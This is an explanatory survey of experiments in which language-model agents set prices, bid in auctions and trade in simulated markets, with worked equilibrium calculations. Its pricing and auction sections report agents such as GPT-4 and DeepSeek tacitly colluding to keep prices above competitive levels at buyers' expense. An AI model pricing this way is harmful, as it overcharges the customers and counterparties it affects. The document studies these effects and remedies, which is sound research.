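In the equilibrium of a single round, a seller with a share s of the customers charges 1 + 0.25/(1 − s). When both sellers do this, each charges 1.47 and earns 22.3. A monopolist that owned both products would also account for the customers each product takes from the other, so it would charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), or 1.92, and earn 33.8 per product. At that price, 27% of customers buy nothing, compared with 6% in equilibrium. Economists call any price above the one-round equilibrium supracompetitive.

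A profit index places the observed result between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (observed profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

If a seller earns 20 in equilibrium, 30 under monopoly and 27 in the experiment, Δ is (27 − 20)/(30 − 20), or 0.7. Δ can also be low because sellers charge so much that customers leave, so it is hard to interpret without the price.

### Why a high price can be rational

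Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one of them drops to 1.66, its best reply. Its profit for that period rises from 33.8 to 41.2, while its rival's falls to about 20. Undercutting is therefore rational in a single round. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the undercutter gains 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later period. With a discount factor of d, undercutting doesn't pay if 7.4 ≤ 11.5 × d/(1 − d), which holds when d is at least 0.39.

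Two sellers that each expect a price cut to start a price war can therefore keep the monopoly price without any agreement, and each is playing a best response to the other. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is rational for each seller, though buyers pay more. This explanation holds only if a rival would notice a price cut and react to it. Otherwise, a seller that keeps its price high is giving up profit.

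### GPT-4 with and without a rival

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into this market. They first tested whether five models could set a sensible price without a rival, running each model three times for 300 periods. Only GPT-4 settled near the most profitable price in all three runs. From period 101, it earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of periods. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant never settled on that price, Llama 2 failed to give valid answers, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs.

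The main experiment, conducted in December 2023 and January 2024, used two GPT-4 agents in 42 runs of 300 periods each. Every period, each agent received its cost, up to 100 periods of history, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also a program. In the last 50 periods, the agents consistently charged prices above the competitive level.

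Fish and colleagues released the first version of their study in January 2024 and had extended it considerably by the August 2026 version. The dates of the data show that they later added auctions (March 2024), experiments on the agents' written plans (autumn 2024), a prompt about discounting (spring 2025) and a test of GPT-5.2 (February 2026).

The GPT-5.2 result is the most useful of these additions because GPT-4 was already old. In 21 runs, GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2, a profit index of 0.43. With the same prompt, GPT-4 earned close to monopoly profits. GPT-5.2 raised profits less but still kept prices well above equilibrium.

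### Harmless-looking phrases

Half of the GPT-4 runs used a prompt that told agents not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The other half used a prompt that encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were significantly higher with the profitability prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, which gives an index of 0.55.

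When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether a seller typically sells more by pricing below its competitor, all of them said yes, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in knowledge. The prompts differ in several places, though, so the experiment can't show which phrase mattered.

The prompt that is best for a pair of sellers is not the best for each seller individually. When an agent with the profitability prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, both charged prices above the competitive level, but the undercutting agent charged less and earned more.

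Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the profitability prompt than with the undercutting prompt. Prices were lower overall than in the original experiment, where both prompts led to supracompetitive prices. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the equilibrium price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below equilibrium.

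Fish and colleagues also added an instruction that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Such an instruction need not lower prices, because a seller needs a discount factor of only 0.39 to sustain even the monopoly price, and a seller that prefers earlier profit can still have a much higher one.

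### Price wars in the agents' plans

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the profitability prompt.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They reset finished runs to a point between periods 2 and 13, erased the agent's insights, and replaced its plans with one of three sentences about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 4% of the monopoly markup of 0.92 (the researchers round it to 5%). With sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. The researchers erased the insights in both versions, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices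 moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that an agent's written plans influence its prices, but weaker evidence that the prospect of retaliation had kept prices up in the first place. The inserted sentences also advised against drastic price cuts or constant undercutting, so an agent that just followed this advice would charge more too. Inserting the same advice without mentioning a price war would separate the two explanations. The effect is also fairly small. With the undercutting prompt, it was 0.058, about a quarter of the gap between those agents' average price and the equilibrium.

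Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents reacted to each other's actual prices. With the profitability prompt, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next period, and about half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the following period. With the undercutting prompt, the agent's reaction to the same 10-cent cut was only about 0.2 cents. The researchers see this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

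But punishment this mild should not deter a seller from cutting its price. According to the estimates for the profitability prompt, if a seller permanently dropped its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would eventually cut its own price by only about 5 cents. Even then, the seller would earn about 39 per period instead of 34. Unless a large cut would provoke a stronger reaction than these averages suggest, the agents were avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started.

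### Low bids in repeated auctions

Two GPT-4 agents behaved similarly in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing, because either could outbid a lower offer. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents bid well below the value and each earned 11.5% of it per round on average. When told that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6%. Fish and colleagues ran each version 12 times.

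If both agents bid zero and shared the wins, each would earn 50% of the value. The low bidders therefore gained less than a quarter of what they could have gained at the auctioneer's expense. One sentence in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the difference between this result and the competitive one.

### Differences in patience and information

Competing firms are unlikely to use identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2025) tested markets in which the agents differed from each other. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. A run ended when the agents' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompt, and short-sighted agents had a factor of 0. In another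 condition, both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices.

In theory, both differences make high prices harder to sustain. A short-sighted seller has no reason to care about a future price war. A seller that can't see its rival's prices may fail to punish a price cut. If it notices a cut with probability r, the discount factor its rival needs to keep its price high rises from 0.39 to 7.4/(7.4 + 11.5r), which is 0.87 when r is 0.1.

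The table gives the average prices, including those from a smaller test of GPT-5-mini with five runs per condition. The implied profit index assumes that both sellers charged the average price.

| | DeepSeek-R1: price | Implied index | GPT-5-mini: price | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
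| One without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. Keppo and colleagues say that the GPT-5-mini results show the same pattern, which is true of prices, but profits moved in the opposite direction. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged far more than a monopolist would and lost many of their customers. Making the agents different brought prices down towards the monopoly price. Buyers paid less, but the sellers would have earned more, so it is hard to describe this as a breakdown of collusion.

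Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly changed the price, which averaged 1.78, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle on a price. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which learns the value of each price by trial and error, had a larger effect. These pairs never settled within 1,000 periods, and prices ended only 2% to 8% above equilibrium.

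### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with up to five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three against 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers, even though the equilibrium price falls as sellers enter. The last column of the next table instead uses the equilibrium price for each number of sellers.

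| Sellers | Price charged | Equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Price above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

When there were three sellers, they charged exactly the monopoly price. With five, they never settled on a common price, but competition did not push prices down to equilibrium either. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price on offer in the last period, so the typical price was probably higher. Adding sellers beyond the third helped buyers, but less than the published percentages imply.

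### Markets with several models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a market with four sellers. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each set to the least reasoning its provider allows. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, using a shortened form of the profitability prompt. With four sellers, the equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

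| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

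Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the market with one of each model had a clearly lower index than the single-model average. None of the differences for particular pairs of models remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

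The agents' opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped adjusting them. In four runs, however, the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half its equilibrium profit. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

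Sellers that kept prices high also earned less than rivals that slightly undercut them. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The profit index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. After period 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. A firm that chose Gemini because all-Gemini markets are profitable could therefore see its rivals get most of the benefit.

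### Dividing markets

Sellers can also avoid competing by leaving each other's markets. In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in a Cournot game, in which sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms could make two goods, and each had lower costs for one of them. The researchers reported that the firms divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the good that the other made more cheaply.

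Whether specialisation harms buyers depends on the firms' costs. Suppose the price of each of two goods is 100 minus the total quantity, and each firm can make one good for 20 a unit and the other for 40, with the cheaper good different for each firm. In the one-round equilibrium, both firms make both goods, the price is about 53 and each firm earns about 1,289. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,600. But if the higher cost were 60 or more, each firm would make only its cheaper good even in equilibrium. Specialisation is therefore evidence of collusion only when the cost difference is small enough for both firms to compete profitably in both goods.

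### Remedies

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the profitability prompt, in seven runs each. Without a remedy, the average price was 1.73. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits lowered it to 1.51, although nobody told the agents about the rule. The deductions grew with past overcharging.

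Adding a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47 had the largest effect. The agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the new equilibrium price of 1.38. The new seller took some of their customers, so part of this fall was due to ordinary competition.

Instructions against collusion had very different effects across experiments. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid it, their price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, so close to cost that the sellers would earn only about a tenth of their equilibrium profit. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion when GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a Cournot game, but an external enforcement mechanism did. A firm therefore can't assume that telling agents to compete will produce competitive or profitable prices.

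### Whether a high price shows collusion

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive result that learning programs produce without human design, so the high prices they found qualify. But inferring from high prices that agents are holding back for fear of retaliation requires assuming that agents that were not colluding would have reached the competitive price. Language models can miss that price for other reasons, as they do in some double auctions with many traders. The GPT-5 nano sellers in Lee's experiment charged more than a monopolist would and gained nothing by it. Economists have raised the same problem with older pricing programs. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who show that programs can reach seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little.

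The single-seller check partly answers this objection by showing that GPT-4 can learn a profitable price from its own results. But the best price in that check was fixed, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 can find a best price that changes with a rival's. High prices could also arise without any threat. If two agents happen to raise and lower their prices together, each loses few customers when it raises its price, just as a monopolist would. The same skill that finds the best price for a single seller could then lead both agents to the monopoly price.

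The intervention on the agents' plans adds evidence that concern about price wars raises prices somewhat, but it doesn't show what the agents would have charged without that concern. The short-sighted pairs in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues are a better control, because they have no reason to fear a future price war. Two short-sighted DeepSeek agents reached almost exactly the equilibrium price, so the higher prices of patient pairs are good evidence that patient DeepSeek agents hold back from undercutting because of its future consequences. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents priced far below equilibrium, so for that model the equilibrium price doesn't reliably predict prices without collusion.

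Replacing one agent with a simple program would test whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. One program would always charge 1.92, and another would charge 1.92 until the agent undercut it and 1.47 from then on. After enough experience with each, an agent that holds back only because of retaliation should drop to about 1.66 against the first program and stay near 1.92 against the second. An agent that charges high prices out of habit would do so against both. One of the DeepSeek runs happened to resemble the first case. A seller that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own at 1.60, and the rival tried undercutting it and settled at 1.55, close to the best reply of 1.53.

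## Trading experiments with a known market price

In a double auction, agents play both the buyers and the sellers, and both sides name prices, whereas the pricing experiments used a formula in place of buyers. The experimenter assigns each trader a reservation price and can calculate the competitive equilibrium from these, but each trader knows only its own. The experiment tests whether the traders still reach the equilibrium price. This is a test of population-level rationality because the result depends on everyone's offers.

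### Smith's classroom market

Most large exchanges run continuous double auctions, in which anyone can make or accept an offer at any time. The highest outstanding bid is the best bid, the lowest outstanding ask is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A buyer who bids at least the best ask crosses the spread and buys immediately at the best ask. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, contrast the continuous auction with a clearing house, which first collects all the offers and then executes the trades at one price. A clearing house leaves out the least competitive offers, whereas a buyer who places a low value on the good can sometimes trade in a continuous auction by finding a cheap seller early.

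Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten tests of such auctions with people, most of them run during class. In the first test, 11 buyers had reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and 11 sellers had the same range of costs. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so the equilibrium is six trades at that price. The largest possible total gain is $7.50. Five trades can capture all of it, because the sixth is between a buyer with a reservation price of $2.00 and a seller with a cost of $2.00, and adds no gain.

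Smith measured how far the prices were from the equilibrium price P₀ with a coefficient of convergence:

α = 100 × √(average of (price − P₀)²) / P₀

Over five rounds, α fell from 11.8 to 3.5, which means that prices were typically about 24 cents away from $2.00 in the first round and about 7 cents away in the last. In the last round, the traders made six trades, none involving a buyer with a value below $2.00 or a seller with a cost above it, so they captured the whole possible gain of $7.50. In the fourth round, one buyer with a value below $2.00 and one seller with a cost above it each made a trade. All prices in the session were between $1.70 and $2.25, so the buyer's value must have been $1.75 and the seller's cost $2.25. Their trades reduced the total gain by $0.50, for an efficiency of 93%. Smith found a strong tendency towards the predicted equilibrium in eight of the ten tests.

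### Random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. Allocative efficiency still came close to 100%.

A market from the start of this reference shows how this can happen. Two buyers have values of 10 and 7, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. Buyers and sellers meet repeatedly in random pairs. The buyer bids a random amount between 0 and its value, the seller asks a random amount between its cost and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 4 trade in 30% of their meetings, compared with about 11% for the buyer with value 7 and the seller with cost 4, and 10% for the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 8. The most valuable trade is therefore the most likely to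 happen first. Although nobody is trying to make a profit, efficiency averages about 93%.

The ban on losses accounts for much of the result. In Smith's market, the buyers' values and the sellers' costs each add up to $22. If random traders without the ban traded until all 22 of them had made a deal, their total gain would be zero. The ban is also not part of the auction's rules. A trader that refuses every loss is already minimally rational, even if it does nothing else sensibly. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 results and found that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

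High efficiency is weak evidence that individual traders are rational. Prices are more informative about learning, because efficiency depends only on who trades, not on what they pay. Low efficiency is also informative, since it can mean the traders did worse than programs that choose at random.

### Language models in Smith's market

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated Smith's first test in September 2026. They used 22 agents, all running on the same model, and ran the market ten times each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had five rounds of up to 300 moves. At every move, a program randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded in that round and gave it the chance to make an offer. The agent saw its limit, the best bid and ask, and the history of all offers. A new offer counted only if it beat the best one on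 its side of the market or crossed the spread.

Agents had instructions in their prompt to maximise profit and never to trade beyond their limit. The market would have accepted a loss-making trade, so agents could have broken the rule against losses, whereas Gode and Sunder's programs could not.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price dispersion (α)** | | | | | |
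| People, 1962 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| **Trades** | | | | | |
| People, 1962 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
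| **Efficiency** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Only the smallest model showed the human pattern of prices moving steadily closer to equilibrium. In the last round, a typical price in GPT-5.4 mini's markets was still 23 cents away from the $2.00 equilibrium, about as far as in the first round of Smith's session. The average price was $2.13, above equilibrium even with 11 sellers competing, so high prices alone do not show that language models are colluding.

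### One cent at a time

GPT-5.4's agents traded so little because they almost never crossed the spread. In all three markets, the large majority of new offers improved on the best existing offer by a single cent. This is the cheapest way to become the best bidder or seller, but it does little to bring about a trade. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 200 of the round's 300 moves. GPT-5.4's agents mostly waited until the spread was close to zero, and the round often ended before that happened.

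A one-cent move is free for the agent but uses up time that all 22 traders share. To that extent, the agents are pursuing small gains that cause larger losses for the group, which is one of the three ways consistent agents can form a wasteful population.

But waiting was probably also a mistake for the individual agent. Suppose a buyer with a value of $2.75 sees a best ask of $2.00 and a best bid of $1.60. It can buy now and earn 75 cents, or bid $1.61 and earn $1.14 if a seller accepts. Waiting earns more on average only if the chance that a seller accepts is above 66%. In GPT-5.4's markets there were about three trades per round, and five buyers had values above $2.00, so on average these buyers had at most a 60% chance of trading at any price. An agent that waits can still switch to buying on its next turn, but the prompt didn't include the number of moves left.

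The missing trades account for only part of GPT-5.4's lost efficiency. With so few trades, the average efficiency could have been at most 79%, but it was 53%. When the spread finally closes near $2.00, the next turn may go to a buyer with a value of $2.25 while one with a value of $3.25 is still waiting. This order hardly matters if everyone who can trade profitably eventually does so, but it can greatly reduce efficiency when the round stops after three trades.

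Reluctance to cross the spread can't explain Gemini's results either. Its agents crossed spreads of about 50 cents on average, so they were the most willing of the three to give up profit for a certain trade. They still made fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini's agents in every round, and efficiency fell from 0.83 to 0.58 over the first four rounds.

GPT-5.4 also did not always protect its profit. Whichever side made the first offer usually asked for a good profit, but the other side's first offer was almost always exactly at the agent's own limit, which would earn it nothing if accepted. Struski and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first price. A simply greedy agent would have opened with a better price for itself, since it could always make a more generous offer later.

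GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. More than 90% of its sellers' improvements were one-cent moves, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Supply and demand in this market are symmetric, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles. The difference is also consistent with prices staying above $2.00 in every round. A firm that has tested an agent as a seller should therefore also test it as a buyer before letting it buy.

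Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. It used more words about strategy and improvement before a one-cent move, and more about urgency and certainty, such as "immediate" and "guarantee", before crossing the spread. This fits the idea that agents prioritize profit early and completing the trade later. But an agent that has decided to trade will naturally write about completing the trade, so the wording doesn't establish why it decided to.

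### Instructions, final calls and an earlier attempt

Smith's subjects may have been less stubborn than the models partly because of their instructions. He told buyers that they should be entirely willing to pay their full reservation price rather than go without the good, and he gave sellers equivalent advice. He also made one or two calls for final offers before closing each round. Struski and colleagues told their agents only to maximise profit, and mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size. Repeating the model experiment with Smith's advice and a final call would test whether the instructions made a difference.

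An earlier experiment suggests that such details matter. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) ran one session of Smith's test with ChatGPT-4. Its program issued up to three final calls per round and did not require each offer to beat the best one so far. The agents made five trades in one round and six in each of the others, far more than the much newer GPT-5.4 made. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which rule was responsible.

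Jia and Yuan concluded that language models cannot reach equilibrium because they don't learn from one round to the next. The average prices in their five rounds were $2.04, $2.20, $2.11, $2.12 and $2.02, so prices did not settle, but a single five-round session is little evidence for a claim about language models in general. Their "coefficient of convergence" is not comparable with Smith's. The published values, such as 4.17 and 20.00, match the distance in cents between the average price and $2.00. On that measure, one trade at $1.50 and one at $2.50 would count as perfect convergence.

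Struski and colleagues' study covers only three models, one pattern of supply and demand, and one human session from 1962. The researchers acknowledge that the cap of 300 moves probably reduced trading, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a flaw because a market is less efficient until it reaches equilibrium. That is true when time matters, but a real exchange would not close after 300 offers that took a few seconds each.

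The most surprising result is that the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced the most efficient market, with an efficiency of 0.91. The researchers are cautious about this result because they did not design the experiment to test model size. Gode and Sunder also found that a market can be efficient without clever traders, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 mini understood the auction better than GPT-5.4 did. Running random programs under the same 300-move cap would show how much of that efficiency the rules alone can produce.

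### Shares with a calculable value

In Smith's market, buyers used up the good and could not resell it. Traders can resell a share, so they may pay more than it is worth in the hope of selling it for even more. When many traders do this, they can create a bubble, in which the price rises far above the share's value and then crashes. Experimenters can detect bubbles by using a share whose value anyone can calculate.

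*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a share that pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 each round with equal probability. Cash earns 5% interest. The average dividend is 0.70, which is also the interest on 14 units of cash, so a risk-neutral trader should value the share at 14. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14, which keeps this value constant.

Each market had 20 agents running on the same model. Every agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash and could leave notes for itself between rounds. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people. The table gives how far the price typically was from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared error, and the pattern that Henning and colleagues judged the closest match.

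| | Typical distance from 14 | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Human |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Human |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | |

All six models kept prices much closer to 14 than people did. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally "textbook-rational", but only two of the six fit that description under their own classification. Grok-2's and Mistral's markets had small bubbles followed by a crash, and GPT-3.5's prices kept rising without crashing.

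Gemini 1.5 Pro's label is also questionable, because risk aversion could explain at least the direction of its agents' error. The agents traded the share below 14 and the price later recovered, which the researchers call erratic because any rational trader should be willing to pay 14. But a risk-averse trader would pay less than 14 for uncertain dividends, and would pay more as fewer of them remained before the guaranteed buyback.

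The researchers also put four agents of each model into a shared market and ran it three times. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of the runs, but a bubble formed in the third, with a lower peak than in the human markets. The models performed similarly, with average final portfolios ranging from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, a difference of about 3%. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a mixed market produces a bubble.

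### Forecasts that make themselves true

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in April 2026 on a different task. Their agents do not trade. Six agents advise imaginary pension funds by forecasting the price of an asset over 50 periods, and a formula turns their forecasts into the price:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate this value, but the prompt does not give them the formula. An agent earns up to 1,300 per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if the forecast is off by more than 7.

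The scoring rewards agents for predicting the price, even when the price is far from the true value. If all six agents keep forecasting 80, the price stays at about 79, almost a third above the true value, but each agent earns about 1,276 of the possible 1,300. If one agent forecasts 60 instead, the price falls to about 76. That agent is wrong by 16 and earns nothing, while the others still earn about 850 each. An agent therefore has good reason to forecast too high when the others do.

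Under the rational expectations hypothesis, agents know the formula and make no systematic errors. The price can then either stay at 60 or follow 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ, where t is the period and c is a positive constant. In this second case, a "rational bubble", the excess over 60 grows by 5% per period, which is just enough to compensate investors for holding an overpriced asset. Faster growth indicates speculation, in which agents assume that a rising price will rise ever more steeply.

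Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, so the price can't exceed about 955. The table compares some of the models with six human markets from a 2008 study. The researchers give peaks as multiples of the true value, and these multiples are converted here into average prices.

| | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half of it |
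|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 95 | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | | |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but at least 79% of each model's agents made biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, although its bubbles formed faster and deflated more slowly.

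The researchers suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability. Weak models don't extrapolate a trend aggressively enough to start a bubble, while strong models calculate that the asset is worth 60. An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the claim about weak models, since the model stopped producing bubbles when its reasoning was switched off. Reasoning brought agents closer to the best answer in several of the auction and shopping experiments, but here it helped them follow a trend away from the true value.

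The second part is less certain, because the strongest models may have recognised the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked about the source, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the study and its main result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the result. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula, which nobody had given it. The researchers argue that this knowledge does not explain the results, since no model copied the human price path. But a model that remembers the study might also remember that the true value is 60, and the three models that stayed near 60 are all among these five. Changing the dividend and interest rate and rewording the task would help separate ability from memory.

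### Markets with several models

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market: Qwen3-14B, OLMO3-7B-Think, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Google's Gemma 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Only the first two produce bubbles when every trader in the market uses the same model. Of 50 mixed-market runs that differed only in their random seeds, 52% had a bubble, and in 12% prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods before the bubble. A researcher who had tested each model separately, or watched only the first half of a run, would not have predicted these late bubbles.

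The stable models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, must have changed their behaviour, because the price rose well above the maximum of about 660 that was possible if they had kept forecasting 60. To study the change, the researchers placed each model separately among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned an average of 536 per period. GPT-5 Mini mixed its own valuation with the trend for longer and earned 320, less than the Qwen agents.

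Gemini 3 Flash shortened price bubbles, while GPT-5 Mini prolonged them. When all six agents were Qwen3-14B, the average bubble peaked after 6.6 periods and lost half its height in 8.6. With Gemini 3 Flash, these times fell to 6.1 and 5.9 periods, and with GPT-5 Mini, both rose to 9.2. GPT-5 Mini pursued its own goal more successfully than Gemini 3 Flash but made prices less stable.

Saxena and colleagues' claim that Gemini exploited the Qwen agents is too strong. The experimenter pays every agent for its own accuracy, so one agent's earnings don't come out of another's. The Qwen agents earned 388 per period with Gemini in the market and 406 with GPT-5 Mini, a difference of about 4%.

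### Why the asset-market results differ

Before *Machine Spirits*, most of the evidence suggested that language models would stabilize a market. *Machine Spirits* describes an earlier experiment by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), *Can Generative AI Agents Behave like Humans?*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in markets where forecasts affect the price. The models behaved differently depending on whether high forecasts raised the price, as with shares, or lowered it, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more of a crop. The agents were not fully rational, and they differed little from one another.

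The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Henning and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, none of which was built to reason at length before answering. The older non-reasoning models in *Machine Spirits*, such as GPT-4o mini, also produced no bubbles. The five models that did are all reasoning models.

The tasks also reward different behavior. Henning and colleagues' traders knew that every share would turn into 14 units of cash on a fixed date, so anyone still holding a share bought at 30 would lose money. The forecasters in *Machine Spirits* had no such date and never owned the asset. Following a bubble was often their most profitable choice, so a high price there is weaker evidence of individual irrationality than one in Henning and colleagues' markets.

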